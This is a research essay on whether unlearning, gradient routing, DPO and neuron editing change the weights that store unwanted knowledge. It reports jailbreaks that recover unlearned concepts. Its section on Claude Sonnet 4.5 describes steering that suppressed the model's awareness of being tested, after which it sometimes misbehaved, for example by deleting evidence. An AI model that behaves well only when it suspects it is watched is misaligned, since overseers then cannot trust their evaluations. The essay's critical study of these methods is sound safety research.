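OracleGrad could change weights only inside the site, so its score of 0.915 isn't a discovery. SimNPO, the best of the ordinary methods, scored barely above chance even though it suppressed most of the addresses. In the larger model, MemFlex and OracleGrad both left 1.6% of tokens correct, but MemFlex's precision was 0.500. Its success at the output therefore didn't show where it had made its changes.

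The small network shows why we should expect this. After planting, its incoming weights are 1, 0 and 0. If we train it to output 0 when x is 1, all three weights have the same gradient, because each adds to the same sum. They all fall by 1/3, to 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3, which makes y 0. The planted weight changes by the same amount as the others, so the precision based on size of change is exactly 0.5. Gradient training changes any weight that can affect the output, and many such weights may have stored nothing.

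The test also puts methods that choose whole components at a disadvantage. LACUNA's planted weights are scattered at random, so every layer and MLP block contains roughly the same share of them. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, and MemFlex, which selects modules using gradients, therefore can't improve their precision by choosing different modules. They would have to distinguish individual weights within a module, and Boglioni and colleagues found that they didn't. In early trials, planting facts in whole attention heads and neurons worked about as well as planting them in scattered weights. A version of LACUNA built that way would test these methods more fairly.

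### What a relearning test can detect

The last column of the table comes from a relearning test, which trains a model a little more after unlearning to see whether the knowledge comes back. The test is meant to catch methods that only override the knowledge.

In the network with x planted in a, setting a's weight to 0 leaves weights of 0, 0 and 0. Setting b's weight to −1 instead leaves 1, −1 and 0. Both edited networks output 0 for every input. If unrelated training then halves b's weight, the first network is unaffected, but in the second y rises to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when x is 1, so half of the behaviour returns without any training on x.

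Training directly on x would not distinguish these two networks. Both start with a sum of 0 and all the weights have equal gradients, so both relearn at exactly the same speed. In real networks, which are not simple sums, left-over knowledge often does speed up relearning. But slow relearning can't prove that the weights no longer hold the knowledge, so the test is more convincing when knowledge comes back than when it doesn't.

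Relearning tests also need a baseline, because any model can learn a fact it is taught. The best baseline is a model that never saw the material. If the unlearned model takes just as long as the baseline to learn the material, it has no measurable head start.

In LACUNA, Boglioni and colleagues trained each unlearned model on the details of other synthetic people, to test whether disturbing the model would bring back the forgotten details without teaching them again directly. They then prompted it 200 times about each of the 100 people it should have forgotten, and counted a leak if the right answer appeared even once. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, and SimNPO did as well as OracleGrad on phone numbers and driver's licences. In the larger model, MemFlex leaked no phone numbers, though the researchers treat this as an isolated exception. The larger model also leaked much less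 overall, and they don't know whether it was more robust or their attack was too simple.

### Reconciling the two results

At first sight the two studies disagree about whether it helps to know where a fact is stored. They measured different things, however, and made different comparisons:

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted site for the facts to forget | 10% of MLP value vectors | 15% of eligible individual weights |
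| Compared with | An equal random site | Methods free to change other weights |
| Same objective on both sides? | Yes | No |
| Main outcome | Balance of forgetting and retention | Forgetting, retention and leakage after relearning |
| Did knowing the site help? | No detectable difference | Yes for email addresses, not for every data type |

Both results could be correct. If a change elsewhere in the model can cancel a fact, unlearning at a random site should appear to work as well as unlearning at the planted one until something disturbs the cancellation. Lee and colleagues ran no relearning test, so they couldn't have detected this difference.

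But LACUNA doesn't establish that OracleGrad was more robust because it changed the right weights. Boglioni and colleagues report no run of OracleGrad on a random set of weights of the same size. OracleGrad also differed from SimNPO in at least three ways, any of which might explain its lower leakage. It was given the site, it could change only 15% of the eligible weights, and it used a different objective, which raises the model's error on the unwanted answers and lowers it on the ones to keep. Restricting the changes to a small set of weights could help wherever those weights are, for example by limiting the damage that later training can reverse.

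Leakage may also depend partly on how thoroughly a method initially suppressed the answers. For email addresses in the smaller model, the methods that left more tokens correct also leaked more. This can't be the whole explanation, because MemFlex completely suppressed driver's licence numbers in that model, yet the researchers found it unusually robust only for phone numbers in the larger one. But a control would also need to remove this difference.

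The missing experiment would confine OracleGrad to a random set of eligible weights outside the six groups, as large as the forget groups' site. It would be easy to run, since the six groups use only 30% of the eligible weights. If OracleGrad leaked just as little there, its advantage would not depend on where the facts were stored. If it leaked much more, that would be the first direct evidence that unlearning at the storage site makes knowledge harder to recover. Adding a relearning test to the experiment with fictional authors would answer the same question. Until someone runs one of these tests, LACUNA is evidence that a method given the right site can work well, but not that it works well because of the site.

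### Training that confines knowledge by design

A developer who trains a model from scratch could plant dangerous knowledge deliberately, in a part of the network that is easy to remove. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to do this in *Gradient Routing*. Training normally sends gradients back through every connection in the network. Gradient routing multiplies them by a chosen factor α on each connection, and the factor depends on the training example:

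routed gradient at v = Σ α(v,u) · (routed gradient at u) · ∂u/∂v,

where the sum covers every later value u that v feeds into. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If α is 0, the example can't teach anything through that connection, though the model still uses the connection to make its prediction.

Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model and routed the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. Afterwards, the words most closely associated with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this absorption. Once part of a network has learned something useful from labelled examples, it also helps with related, unlabelled ones, which reduces the pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing. Absorption matters because a developer will never label every dangerous document, and the alternative,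 filtering, removes only the labelled ones.

The early results on removal were mixed. In a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, routing beat filtering when some of the unwanted stories were unlabeled. When all of them were labeled, filtering was the most robust to retraining, and routing did no better than RMU once the researchers allowed for its general harm to the model. In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, deleting the region for virology raised the loss (prediction error) by 1.69 on biology text but by 1.94 on ordinary text. The damage became selective only after a little repair training. The loss was then 0.18 higher on biology text, even after retraining on two biology examples, and 0.03 higher on ordinary text.

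Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, setting aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. Articles labelled as biology could change only the weights in these heads and neurons. They also trained the model on some non-biology articles with these weights switched off, so that it could work without them. After training, they set the weights to zero.

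Shilov and colleagues' relearning test included models that had never seen the material as a baseline. They trained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model does. This took 50 steps for a model unlearned with RMU and 350 for the model with confined knowledge. A model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles also took 350, and one whose training left out only the biology articles took 325. The model with confined knowledge may have relearned slowly partly because it was slightly worse overall, since confinement wasted about 5% of the training compute. When the researchers compared it with an undertrained filtered model that was equally good at general text, the two relearned at similar rates in the later stages.

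They also measured how much knowledge was stored outside the planted site. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, they confined Spanish but left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish weights, the model retained as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so the leakage was 0.965/144, or about 0.7%. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The low leakage is direct evidence of absorption, but it also shows that confinement can be partial.

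*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version, which adds a small removable MLP module to each layer for every sensitive subject, so that a developer can offer different customers different combinations. An 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering the subject out of the training data. The model also resisted relearning about as well as a filtered one, and better than models that went through unlearning after training. The relearning test used only about half a million tokens per subject, and with much more training even a filtered model should regain some of the capability.

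In the 800-million-parameter model, text about a sensitive subject always updated that subject's module, but half the time it updated the shared weights too. Roland and colleagues did this deliberately because it improves performance when the module is present. Training could therefore have stored the subject outside the module as well, and the evidence that little of it remains there comes from the tests run after the module was removed.

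These methods only delete weights, so they can't work by overriding the knowledge. The models also relearn it as slowly as a filtered model does. Together, these findings are much stronger evidence that the knowledge was stored at a site than a successful edit is. They don't replace the control missing from LACUNA, because these models differ from ordinary ones in their whole training, not just in where someone later intervened.

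### Does planted knowledge resemble ordinary knowledge?

Planted sites may have little in common with the places where ordinary training stores facts. Ordinary training can change any weight, and presumably changes those that reduce the error fastest, whereas a researcher usually picks the planted site at random. In LACUNA, the models failed to memorize enough when each group had only 1% or 2% of the eligible weights. Even with 5%, which is tens of millions of weights in the smaller model, they memorized less than without restrictions. It seems the models would have used more weights, or different ones, if training had allowed it.

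The planted facts are also unusual because an invented person's phone number has no connection to anything else the model has learned, whereas knowledge about dangerous viruses overlaps with ordinary biology. The Wikipedia experiment is more realistic in this respect, but it changed how the model learned from the start. Chang and colleagues also point out that some weights in a planted site may not contribute to the memory. The true site could therefore be a small part of the one the researchers recorded.

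Some evidence points the other way. Lee and colleagues chose 10% of the value vectors because models restricted to that share learned the facts about as well as models with all their weights free to change. Boglioni and colleagues trained a classifier to spot the planted weights from their statistics, and it did only slightly better than guessing. In the experiments on memorized text, the methods ranked the same way on planted sentences and on text from ordinary training. That match is limited evidence, because the test on ordinary text used ablation, which can't show where the text was stored.

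Some claims depend more than others on planted storage resembling natural storage. Hard Concrete's success in finding planted neurons may not carry over to facts that a model learned gradually from thousands of documents. LACUNA's low scores may not carry over either, because scattered weights could be harder to find than a natural site. Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary models may not store memories in very localized places, and suggest confining sensitive data during training instead. The experiment with fictional authors doesn't depend on this resemblance, because a single counterexample is enough to show that successful unlearning at a site doesn't prove the information was stored there.

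## What it takes for a safety intervention to act at the right site

A developer who says that a safety intervention acted at the right site could mean that it changed the storage site, the weights that supplied the unwanted knowledge. They could also mean that it changed a carrier, a part of the model whose activations the unwanted behaviour depends on. Or they could mean only that it changed the part where intervening had the largest effect on the behaviour with the least damage to everything else. The experiments with planted facts show that these sites can differ, since a model can forget a fact while the weights that stored it stay frozen.

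Which meaning matters depends on what the developer claims:

| Claim | What the intervention has to change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Our filter stops users from seeing this information." | Nothing in the model | A filter is a separate program that checks the model's answers. |
| "The model rarely does this in ordinary use." | Whatever gives the best result | Only the behaviour matters. |
| "We switched off the model's suspicion that this was a test, and it still behaved well." | A carrier | The conclusion is about something the model normally uses. |
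| "The weights we released no longer contain this knowledge." | The storage site | Anyone who has the weights can retrain or edit them. |

A claim of permanent removal requires changing the storage site, but that isn't enough. In the small network, if only a's weight is set to 0, the output still follows x, and if all three weights are lowered by 2/3, x can still be read at every unit. To remove knowledge permanently, an intervention has to reach all the weights that supply it and leave them unable to do so.

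### Changing the layers that look up a fact

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence that the choice of site matters in ordinary models. They used Gemma-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, and facts about which of three sports each of 1,567 athletes plays. Following earlier research, they assumed that a model answers questions about these facts in two stages. In the lookup stage, early MLP layers add the sport to the residual stream at the athlete's name. In the extraction stage, later components read the sport and turn it into an answer.

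This suggests why causal tracing and attribution patching could identify the wrong site. They rank components by their effect on the final answer, so they may favour the extraction stage. If training changes only the components that complete "LeBron James plays the sport of", the sport is still in the residual stream, and the components that answer a multiple-choice question may still be able to read it. If training changes the lookup stage instead, the sport never reaches either set of components.

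To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained probes to predict the correct sport after each layer and looked for where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in the other two models. For facts from CounterFact, which have too many possible answers for this kind of probe, they first used patching to find the components that directly affect the answer, then looked for MLP layers that act through those components.

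They then fine-tuned only the chosen components, using the same number of parameters for the lookup layers, causal tracing, attribution patching and a random selection. In one experiment, they trained the models to forget the sport of every basketball player:

| Components trained | Correct with the original wording | Correct on multiple choice | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
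| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Attribution patching is the clearest failure. The knowledge seemed completely gone when the questions used the original wording, but the model still got three quarters of the multiple-choice questions right. The advantage of the lookup layers over training the whole model is harder to interpret. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, and training the whole model had already brought the score below that. The forgotten answer was also always "basketball", so a model could do well by never choosing that word. It could do this without lowering its score on the athletes it was supposed to remember, since none of them played basketball.

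A second task avoids this problem. Guo and colleagues took 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports and taught the models a wrong sport for each. Only edits to the lookup layers carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions, where models edited there gave the new answer over 40% more often than models edited at any other site.

Guo and colleagues also ran a relearning test, in which they retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited at the sites identified with causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten answers, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers. But models edited at random components, in all the MLP layers or throughout did about as well as those edited at the lookup layers. The test is therefore better evidence that causal tracing led to a bad site than that the lookup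 layers were an especially good one. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7%, which is too little to separate the methods.

The random selection wasn't a fully matched control either. Guo and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for the lookup layers, for the components chosen by causal tracing and for the whole model, but reused the causal tracing settings for the random components, even though they had found that the best rate was quite sensitive to which components they trained. A poor learning rate could partly explain why training the random components didn't make the model forget even the original wording.

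The evidence for their explanation is mixed. After edits at the causal tracing sites, probes could still recover the original sport almost perfectly in some early layers, while edits to the lookup layers left the least trace of it. We would expect this if causal tracing had missed the lookup stage. But in one CounterFact experiment, the components that causal tracing selected contained 36% of the lookup parameters and only 30% of the extraction parameters. Attribution patching fits the explanation much better, since the components it selected contained 9% of the lookup parameters and at least half of the extraction parameters.

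Even if the lookup layers are the best place to edit, they may not be where the model stored the sports. The sport first becomes readable there, which is some evidence for storage. But an edit that overrode the sport in early layers, before anything else could read it, would produce the same results. The lookup layers are all early, whereas the random components came from anywhere in the model, so comparing them can't separate the effect of storage from that of depth.

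Depth could also explain why these results differ from the experiment with fictional authors, where unlearning worked equally well at the planted site and at a random one. Both sites consisted of vectors scattered across every layer, so they didn't differ in depth. Whether an edit comes before the components that read a fact may matter much more than which weights it changes at that depth.

### Concept vectors that survive unlearning

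Another way to check whether unlearning reached the right site is to compare particular weights before and after. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* for MLP value vectors, the vectors that neurons add to the residual stream. Multiplying a value vector by the model's output matrix gives each token a score, and the vector promotes the tokens with the highest scores. For one vector in layer 20 of Llama 2 7B, the top tokens included "Harry", "Hog" and "wand". Hong and colleagues call such vectors concept vectors.

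Hong and colleagues started with 352,256 candidate vectors in each of two models, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B. They discarded 30% of them using a simple score, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the rest expressed a concept, and reviewed the best ones by hand. They then added random noise to each remaining vector and kept it only if the model's answers changed substantially for questions about its concept but not for questions about five other concepts. This left 285 concept vectors.

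The table gives some of the results for Llama 2. Token overlap is the number of top tokens that a concept vector had both before and after unlearning, divided by the number it had at either time. The other two columns measure how closely the model's answers match its original ones, where 1 means identical:

| Method | Token overlap | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
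| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Preference training | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| MEMIT, adapted for removal | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Needle | 0.022 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

Gradient difference raises the model's error on text about the concept while trying to preserve its predictions on other text. It changed the model's answers a lot but left the concept vectors almost unchanged, with an average cosine similarity of 0.999. Restricting another fine-tuning method to the MLP matrices that contain these vectors made little difference. MEMIT changed the vectors more. Needle has an advantage because it is given the concept vector. It adds noise to damage the vector, then trains it to make text about the concept less likely.

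An unchanged vector doesn't prove that the knowledge is still available, because unlearning could have changed the weights that activate the neuron so that the vector was never used. Here the neurons were still adding their vectors to the stream, so that doesn't seem to have happened. On questions about ten concepts, their average activation fell from 2.50 to 2.14 after gradient difference and to 1.42 after preference training.

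Hong and colleagues then tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Two handwritten jailbreaks raised the activation after gradient difference to 3.07 and 3.14, which Hong and colleagues interpret as undoing the suppression. But the same prompts raised the activation in the original model by a similar amount, from 2.50 to 3.34 and 3.58. The jailbreaks may simply make the model use these neurons more, whether or not anyone has tried to unlearn the concept. A jailbreak in a less widely spoken language lowered the activation in all three models.

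Damaging the concept vectors made the knowledge harder to extract. For the same ten concepts in Llama 2, Needle could hold the target concept's score under jailbreaks to at most 0.05 while keeping the score for other concepts at 0.7 to 0.8. Jailbreaks recovered far more of the target knowledge after fine-tuning with methods that preserved other knowledge equally well. Resistance to jailbreaks is better evidence for acting on particular weights than a change in ordinary answers would be.

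But the benchmark favours Needle, because it includes only concepts for which damaging one vector had already worked. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and treat Needle's performance as an upper limit. In the main comparison, shown in the table, Needle also affected other concepts nearly as much as the target concept.

These results show that the concept vectors are useful places to edit, and probably carriers. They are weaker evidence that the vectors store the concept because, as with any ablation, the damaged neurons may only have passed on what earlier weights supplied. A vector that promotes "Hog" and "wand" could also help the model use the right vocabulary without storing who Harry Potter's friends are. For a developer, the more important result is that unlearning methods changed the model's answers without changing vectors that contributed to the original answers.

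### When unwanted knowledge shares its site

Changing the storage site may not give the best result if the same weights also store knowledge that the developer wants to keep. Researchers call this *entanglement*. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested how much entanglement matters by varying the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same.

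Six 254-million-parameter models were trained on Wikipedia using the method from *Beyond Data Filtering*, which confines biology to a few weights in each layer. The models had confined training for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps, and ordinary training before that. The more confined training a model had, the further apart its final activations were for biology and non-biology articles. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%.

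Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods without using any information about the confined weights. They compared the damage to other knowledge once the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4. Two of the methods did about a quarter as much damage to the least entangled models as to the ordinarily trained model. With the third, the damage was lower by a factor of only about 1.3, and the error ranges overlapped.

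This is good evidence that how a model learns something affects how cleanly it can be removed later. It doesn't show whether entanglement matters more than storage location, because the experiment wasn't designed to compare them. Confined training changes both, since it separates biology from other knowledge and concentrates it in a few known weights. Unlearning may have done less damage because biology text now produces its largest gradients in those weights. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed properties other than entanglement.

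Freezing the confined weights during unlearning would test this. If the least entangled models were still damaged less, their advantage couldn't come from changes to the weights at the storage site. If the advantage disappeared, location would be the more likely explanation.

### How preference training reduces toxic language

Researchers have also disagreed about the site at which ordinary safety training acts. Developers often use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. If y₊ is the preferred response and y₋ is the other one, the model learns to minimize

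−log σ(β · [log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))]),

where π is the probability the model now gives a response, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred response more strongly than it used to. It depends only on the output, so training can change any weights that help.

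In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined what DPO changed in the 24-layer GPT-2 medium. They trained a probe to recognize toxic comments, then found the 128 MLP value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Many of these promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations reduced the toxicity of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305, on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO reduced it to 0.208.

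DPO had barely altered the toxic vectors or any other weights, but the toxic neurons had become less active. Lee, Bai and colleagues concluded that small changes across many layers add up to an offset in the residual stream, which steers it away from the patterns that activate these neurons. They also made the model toxic again by reactivating the neurons. On this account, DPO changes weights throughout the model but takes effect through a few neurons.

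Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured how much of the effect those carriers explain. They took the original model, set the toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO, and calculated

share of effect = (toxicity before − toxicity after patching) / (toxicity before − toxicity after DPO).

For GPT-2 medium, patching 256 neurons reduced toxicity from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO reduced it to 0.210. The share was therefore 0.080/0.335, or about 24%. They also tried a narrower definition that included only neurons whose ten most promoted tokens contained a toxic word:

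| Model | 256 neurons closest to the probe | Neurons that promote toxic words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 23.9% | 19.7% (59 neurons) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.1% | 2.0% (7 neurons) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.5% | 0.4% (3 neurons) |
| Mistral 7B | 16.5% | 0.6% (14 neurons) |

The toxic-neuron explanation therefore works best in the model for which researchers proposed it, and even there it leaves out most of the effect. The exact share it explains depends on the measure. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* reports 31.8%, based on how far the neurons' contributions moved along a toxicity probe rather than on the text the model produced. Patched effects also don't have to sum to 100%, so 24% for these neurons doesn't mean that other neurons account for exactly 76%.

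Yang and colleagues reproduced most or all of DPO's effect on toxicity by patching every neuron whose contribution to the toxic direction had fallen. These made up more than half of the MLP neurons in each model, so the result hardly narrows down where the effect is located. The remaining neurons had shifted slightly towards toxicity, which may be why leaving them unpatched sometimes reduced toxicity more than DPO did.

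They also tried making small changes to the activations of 55% of the neurons, without retraining the model. This matched or beat DPO at reducing toxicity in all four models, with slightly worse scores on a test of language quality. If the right site is the one where intervening gives the best result, then here it was spread across about half the network. Neither intervention would support a claim that the model can no longer produce toxic language, because both leave the toxic vectors in the weights.

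### Editing "safety neurons"

Some newer methods still assume that safety depends on a small set of neurons. Models often refuse harmful requests more reliably in English than in languages with less training data, and Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) use this assumption to address the problem in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*. They look for the MLP neurons whose activations differ most between harmful and harmless requests, then change only those neurons' incoming weights so that a harmful request in Bengali, for example, produces activations more like those for the same request in English.

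They calculate the change ΔW directly instead of training it, by minimizing

‖X_harm ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_safe ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖².

X_harm contains the layer's inputs for harmful requests in the other language, and D is the gap between the neurons' current values and the English targets. The second term penalizes changes on harmless requests, whose inputs are in X_safe, and the third keeps the edit small. Limiting the rank of ΔW also restricts the edit to a few directions.

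The edit often reduced unsafe answers. Qwen 2.5 7B's unsafe answers to 313 harmful requests in Bengali fell from 98 to 60. But in Hebrew, unsafe answers rose from 109 to 115 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 39 to 46 in the 3B version.

The abstract describes safety capabilities as localized in a sparse set of neurons, but the formal assumption is only that a sparse subset can effectively *influence* safety. The experiments support this second claim, which is about where to edit the model. Multiplying the activations of the English safety neurons also reduced harmful answers in several languages. These results don't show that the model stores its safety training in these neurons, or that editing other neurons would work less well.

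One of the paper's own tests shows that the method doesn't need one particular set of neurons. Liang and colleagues replaced their neurons with a set chosen by ranking neurons on their weights in a probe for harmful requests. In Llama 3.2 1B, the share of unsafe answers fell from 28.3% to 14.9% with the probe's neurons and to 17.5% with their own. The gap is about as large as the variation from changing the rank limit, so it doesn't mean that the probe's neurons were better. If the two sets have few neurons in common, many sites may work, as they did for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, but if they overlap heavily, the result is better evidence for a compact site.

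The main comparisons don't include a matched random control, which would help distinguish these possibilities. The chosen neurons also vary by language and overlap least among languages with little training data. A set of "safety neurons" may be specific to the inputs used to find it, like the neurons that Chen and colleagues found for different wordings of a fact.

### Steering a model during safety tests

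A laboratory may also intervene on a model to learn about it, without intending to keep the change. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model in 2025, describes one such experiment. The model often recognized that it was being tested, so its good behaviour might have depended on that recognition. Anthropic's researchers tried to suppress the recognition by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations or subtracting one while the model runs.

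They used two kinds of vector. Some came from sparse autoencoder features that seemed to represent suspicion, such as one for fake or suspicious content. Others were contrastive vectors, calculated from the difference in activations between two descriptions of the same situation. In one pair, the first description said the assistant was being tested in a simulated conversation, and the second said it was talking to a user.

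The main test had 100 invented scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. Without steering, the model said more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the vectors made it mention testing significantly less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios, though for most vectors the rate was between 0% and 5%.

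As a control, the researchers steered with vectors of the same length along ten random sparse autoencoder features. These vectors reduced mentions of testing by a smaller amount and never caused misbehaviour. This is good evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that any strong enough disturbance makes the model misbehave.

This control has limits. Anthropic matched the length of the random vectors to the other autoencoder features but not to the contrastive vectors, whose lengths varied. Ten directions is also a small sample. By the formula used earlier for random networks, a vector chosen in advance that beats all ten has a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09. Disturbing a random feature could also be harmless simply because the feature may have little to do with these scenarios. A harder test would use features that are equally active in the scenarios but represent something else,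 such as company email or file management.

It also matters whether the vectors carry the model's suspicion or are only places where an edit can cause misbehaviour. If a vector mixed suspicion with ethical concern, subtracting it could make the model behave worse even if suspicion had no effect. Anthropic's researchers couldn't rule this out, though they thought it unlikely because neither the sentence pairs nor the features seemed to refer to ethics. They also warned that steering may have impaired the model's reasoning. The results varied between tests, and steering never caused misbehaviour on a set of scenarios about financial crime.

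Later tests with other kinds of vector raise similar questions. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that positive emotions reduced deliberation and increased destructive actions. Attributing such an effect to emotion would require showing that equally strong changes along unrelated directions don't also reduce deliberation.

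For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic also checked whether the features mattered when nobody was steering the model. The researchers ran an earlier version 10 times on each of the 100 scenarios and looked at the runs in which it didn't mention testing. In those runs, the features' activations were only slightly better than chance at predicting whether the model would misbehave. This suggests that the features carry some information relevant to the model's normal behaviour but explain only a small part of it.

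## A standard of evidence for right-site claims

Studies of safety interventions often show that changing some neurons changes a behaviour, then describe those neurons as where the model stores it. Three recent papers propose reporting rules that would make this overstatement easier to spot. Together they contain much of what a standard for location claims needs, though none is specifically about location.

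### Three proposals for reporting

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, called in May for interpretability papers to disclose their identification assumptions. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a measured effect to establish the causal claim drawn from it. For activation patching they list three: the chosen components include every pathway that matters, the patch doesn't work through a normally inactive pathway, and the output measure captures the behaviour of interest. Earlier experiments found cases where each of these fails. Their proposal has five requirements:

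1. Make clear in the abstract whether the main finding is causal or only an association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section of the main text, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test that could refute it, an analysis of how the results would change if it were false, or a description of a finding that would count against it.
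5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

This standard is modeled on econometrics, where researchers who say that a policy had an effect also have to say what must be true for their data to show it. Econometricians still disagree about whether these assumptions hold, but readers know which assumptions are in dispute. Lin and Liu sum up the problem in interpretability as "Validation is not identification." A large patching effect shows that an intervention worked, but it doesn't establish that the result singles out one mechanism.

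Lin and Liu audited ten papers from four areas of interpretability and found that none had a dedicated section on identification assumptions. Six discussed their assumptions in part, and the other four didn't discuss them at all. Only two clearly separated a good test result from a reason to accept the causal claim, and both were critiques of existing methods. A second audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated section.

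The second result adds almost nothing, because the two people who coded the 30 papers saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue. An abstract can't show whether the main text has a section on assumptions. The coders also agreed only weakly about whether papers partly disclosed their assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The first audit did look at main texts, but one person coded it, and Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand. Even a random sample of ten would leave a lot of uncertainty. If 26% of all papers had such a section, a random ten would include no paper with one about 5% of the time. Lin and Liu accept that they can't estimate how common the problem is, and argue that a causal claim needs stated assumptions however many papers omit them.

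Joshi and colleagues focus on how claims are worded. They rank claims on the ladder of association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their February 2026 paper includes a checklist on which researchers state what quantity they measured, which rung their method reaches, which rung their claim needs, and which alternative explanations remain. If the claim is on a higher rung than the method, the researchers should either run a stronger experiment or weaken the claim.

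Joshi and colleagues had an AI model classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Of the 185 it could score, 53.5% used language that a reader could take as stronger than the method supports. The figure fell to 47% when they stopped counting conventional phrases such as "the circuit", and to 42% when the same model repeated the task with a fixed prompt. Seven models that classified the same claims agreed only moderately on how strong each claim was. The share therefore depends a good deal on how one reads ordinary verbs. Joshi and colleagues stress that it doesn't measure whether the findings are correct.

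The verbs are hard to grade even for them. Their instructions to the AI models put "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. An author who followed the checklist could still have a claim flagged under the instructions. A standard based on experiments avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what a verb usually implies.

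They also put "stores" on the counterfactual rung, citing a paper that used causal tracing and weight editing but described its results in terms of storage. This fits the distinction between carrying and storing, though counterfactual questions about a neural network vary in difficulty. Some are easy to answer, because one can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. Questions about storage are harder, because rerunning the training of a large model takes a great deal of compute.

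*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a statistical estimate. It asks researchers to specify the behaviour, the inputs, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure fit. They should then report how well the best explanation fits and how uncertain it is, compare it with a baseline such as a network with random weights, and state the scope of the claim. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them. In the small network, where a and b are redundant, the report should be "a or b", not whichever unit the search returned.

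The paper also shows why a narrower test can't rule out more explanations. Any explanation that perfectly fits the results on a hundred prompts also fits the results on any one of them. So patching a model on only one of those prompts leaves at least as many sites that fit perfectly as patching it on all hundred, and possibly many more.

### Cost, boilerplate and usefulness

One objection to these tests is that they take too much computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many baselines need little. Shuffling labels or resetting one block doesn't require retraining the model, researchers can reuse saved activations to estimate uncertainty, and 20 random comparisons are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048. This is a good answer for tests that only read or patch activations, but it's less convincing for interventions that researchers have to optimize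 separately at every site.

Authors may also meet the requirements with boilerplate. Lin and Liu acknowledge this risk, but they offer templates for authors to copy, which could make it worse. Their fourth requirement, to name a finding that would count against an assumption, is the best protection because it's hard to meet without thinking about the particular experiment.

A more fundamental objection is that if an intervention reliably makes a model safer, a developer may not need to know whether it acted on the true site. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one set of tests may not carry over to new conditions, and cite edits that fail on paraphrases and probes that fail on new kinds of data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts usefulness as a goal but points out that a benchmark without a baseline can still produce false discoveries.

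The objection is right about many practical claims. A developer who says only that a model now refuses more harmful requests doesn't need to locate refusal. But if the developer releases the weights, tests of ordinary behaviour don't show what will happen when other people retrain the model. It therefore makes sense to ask for more evidence only when a claim goes beyond ordinary behaviour.

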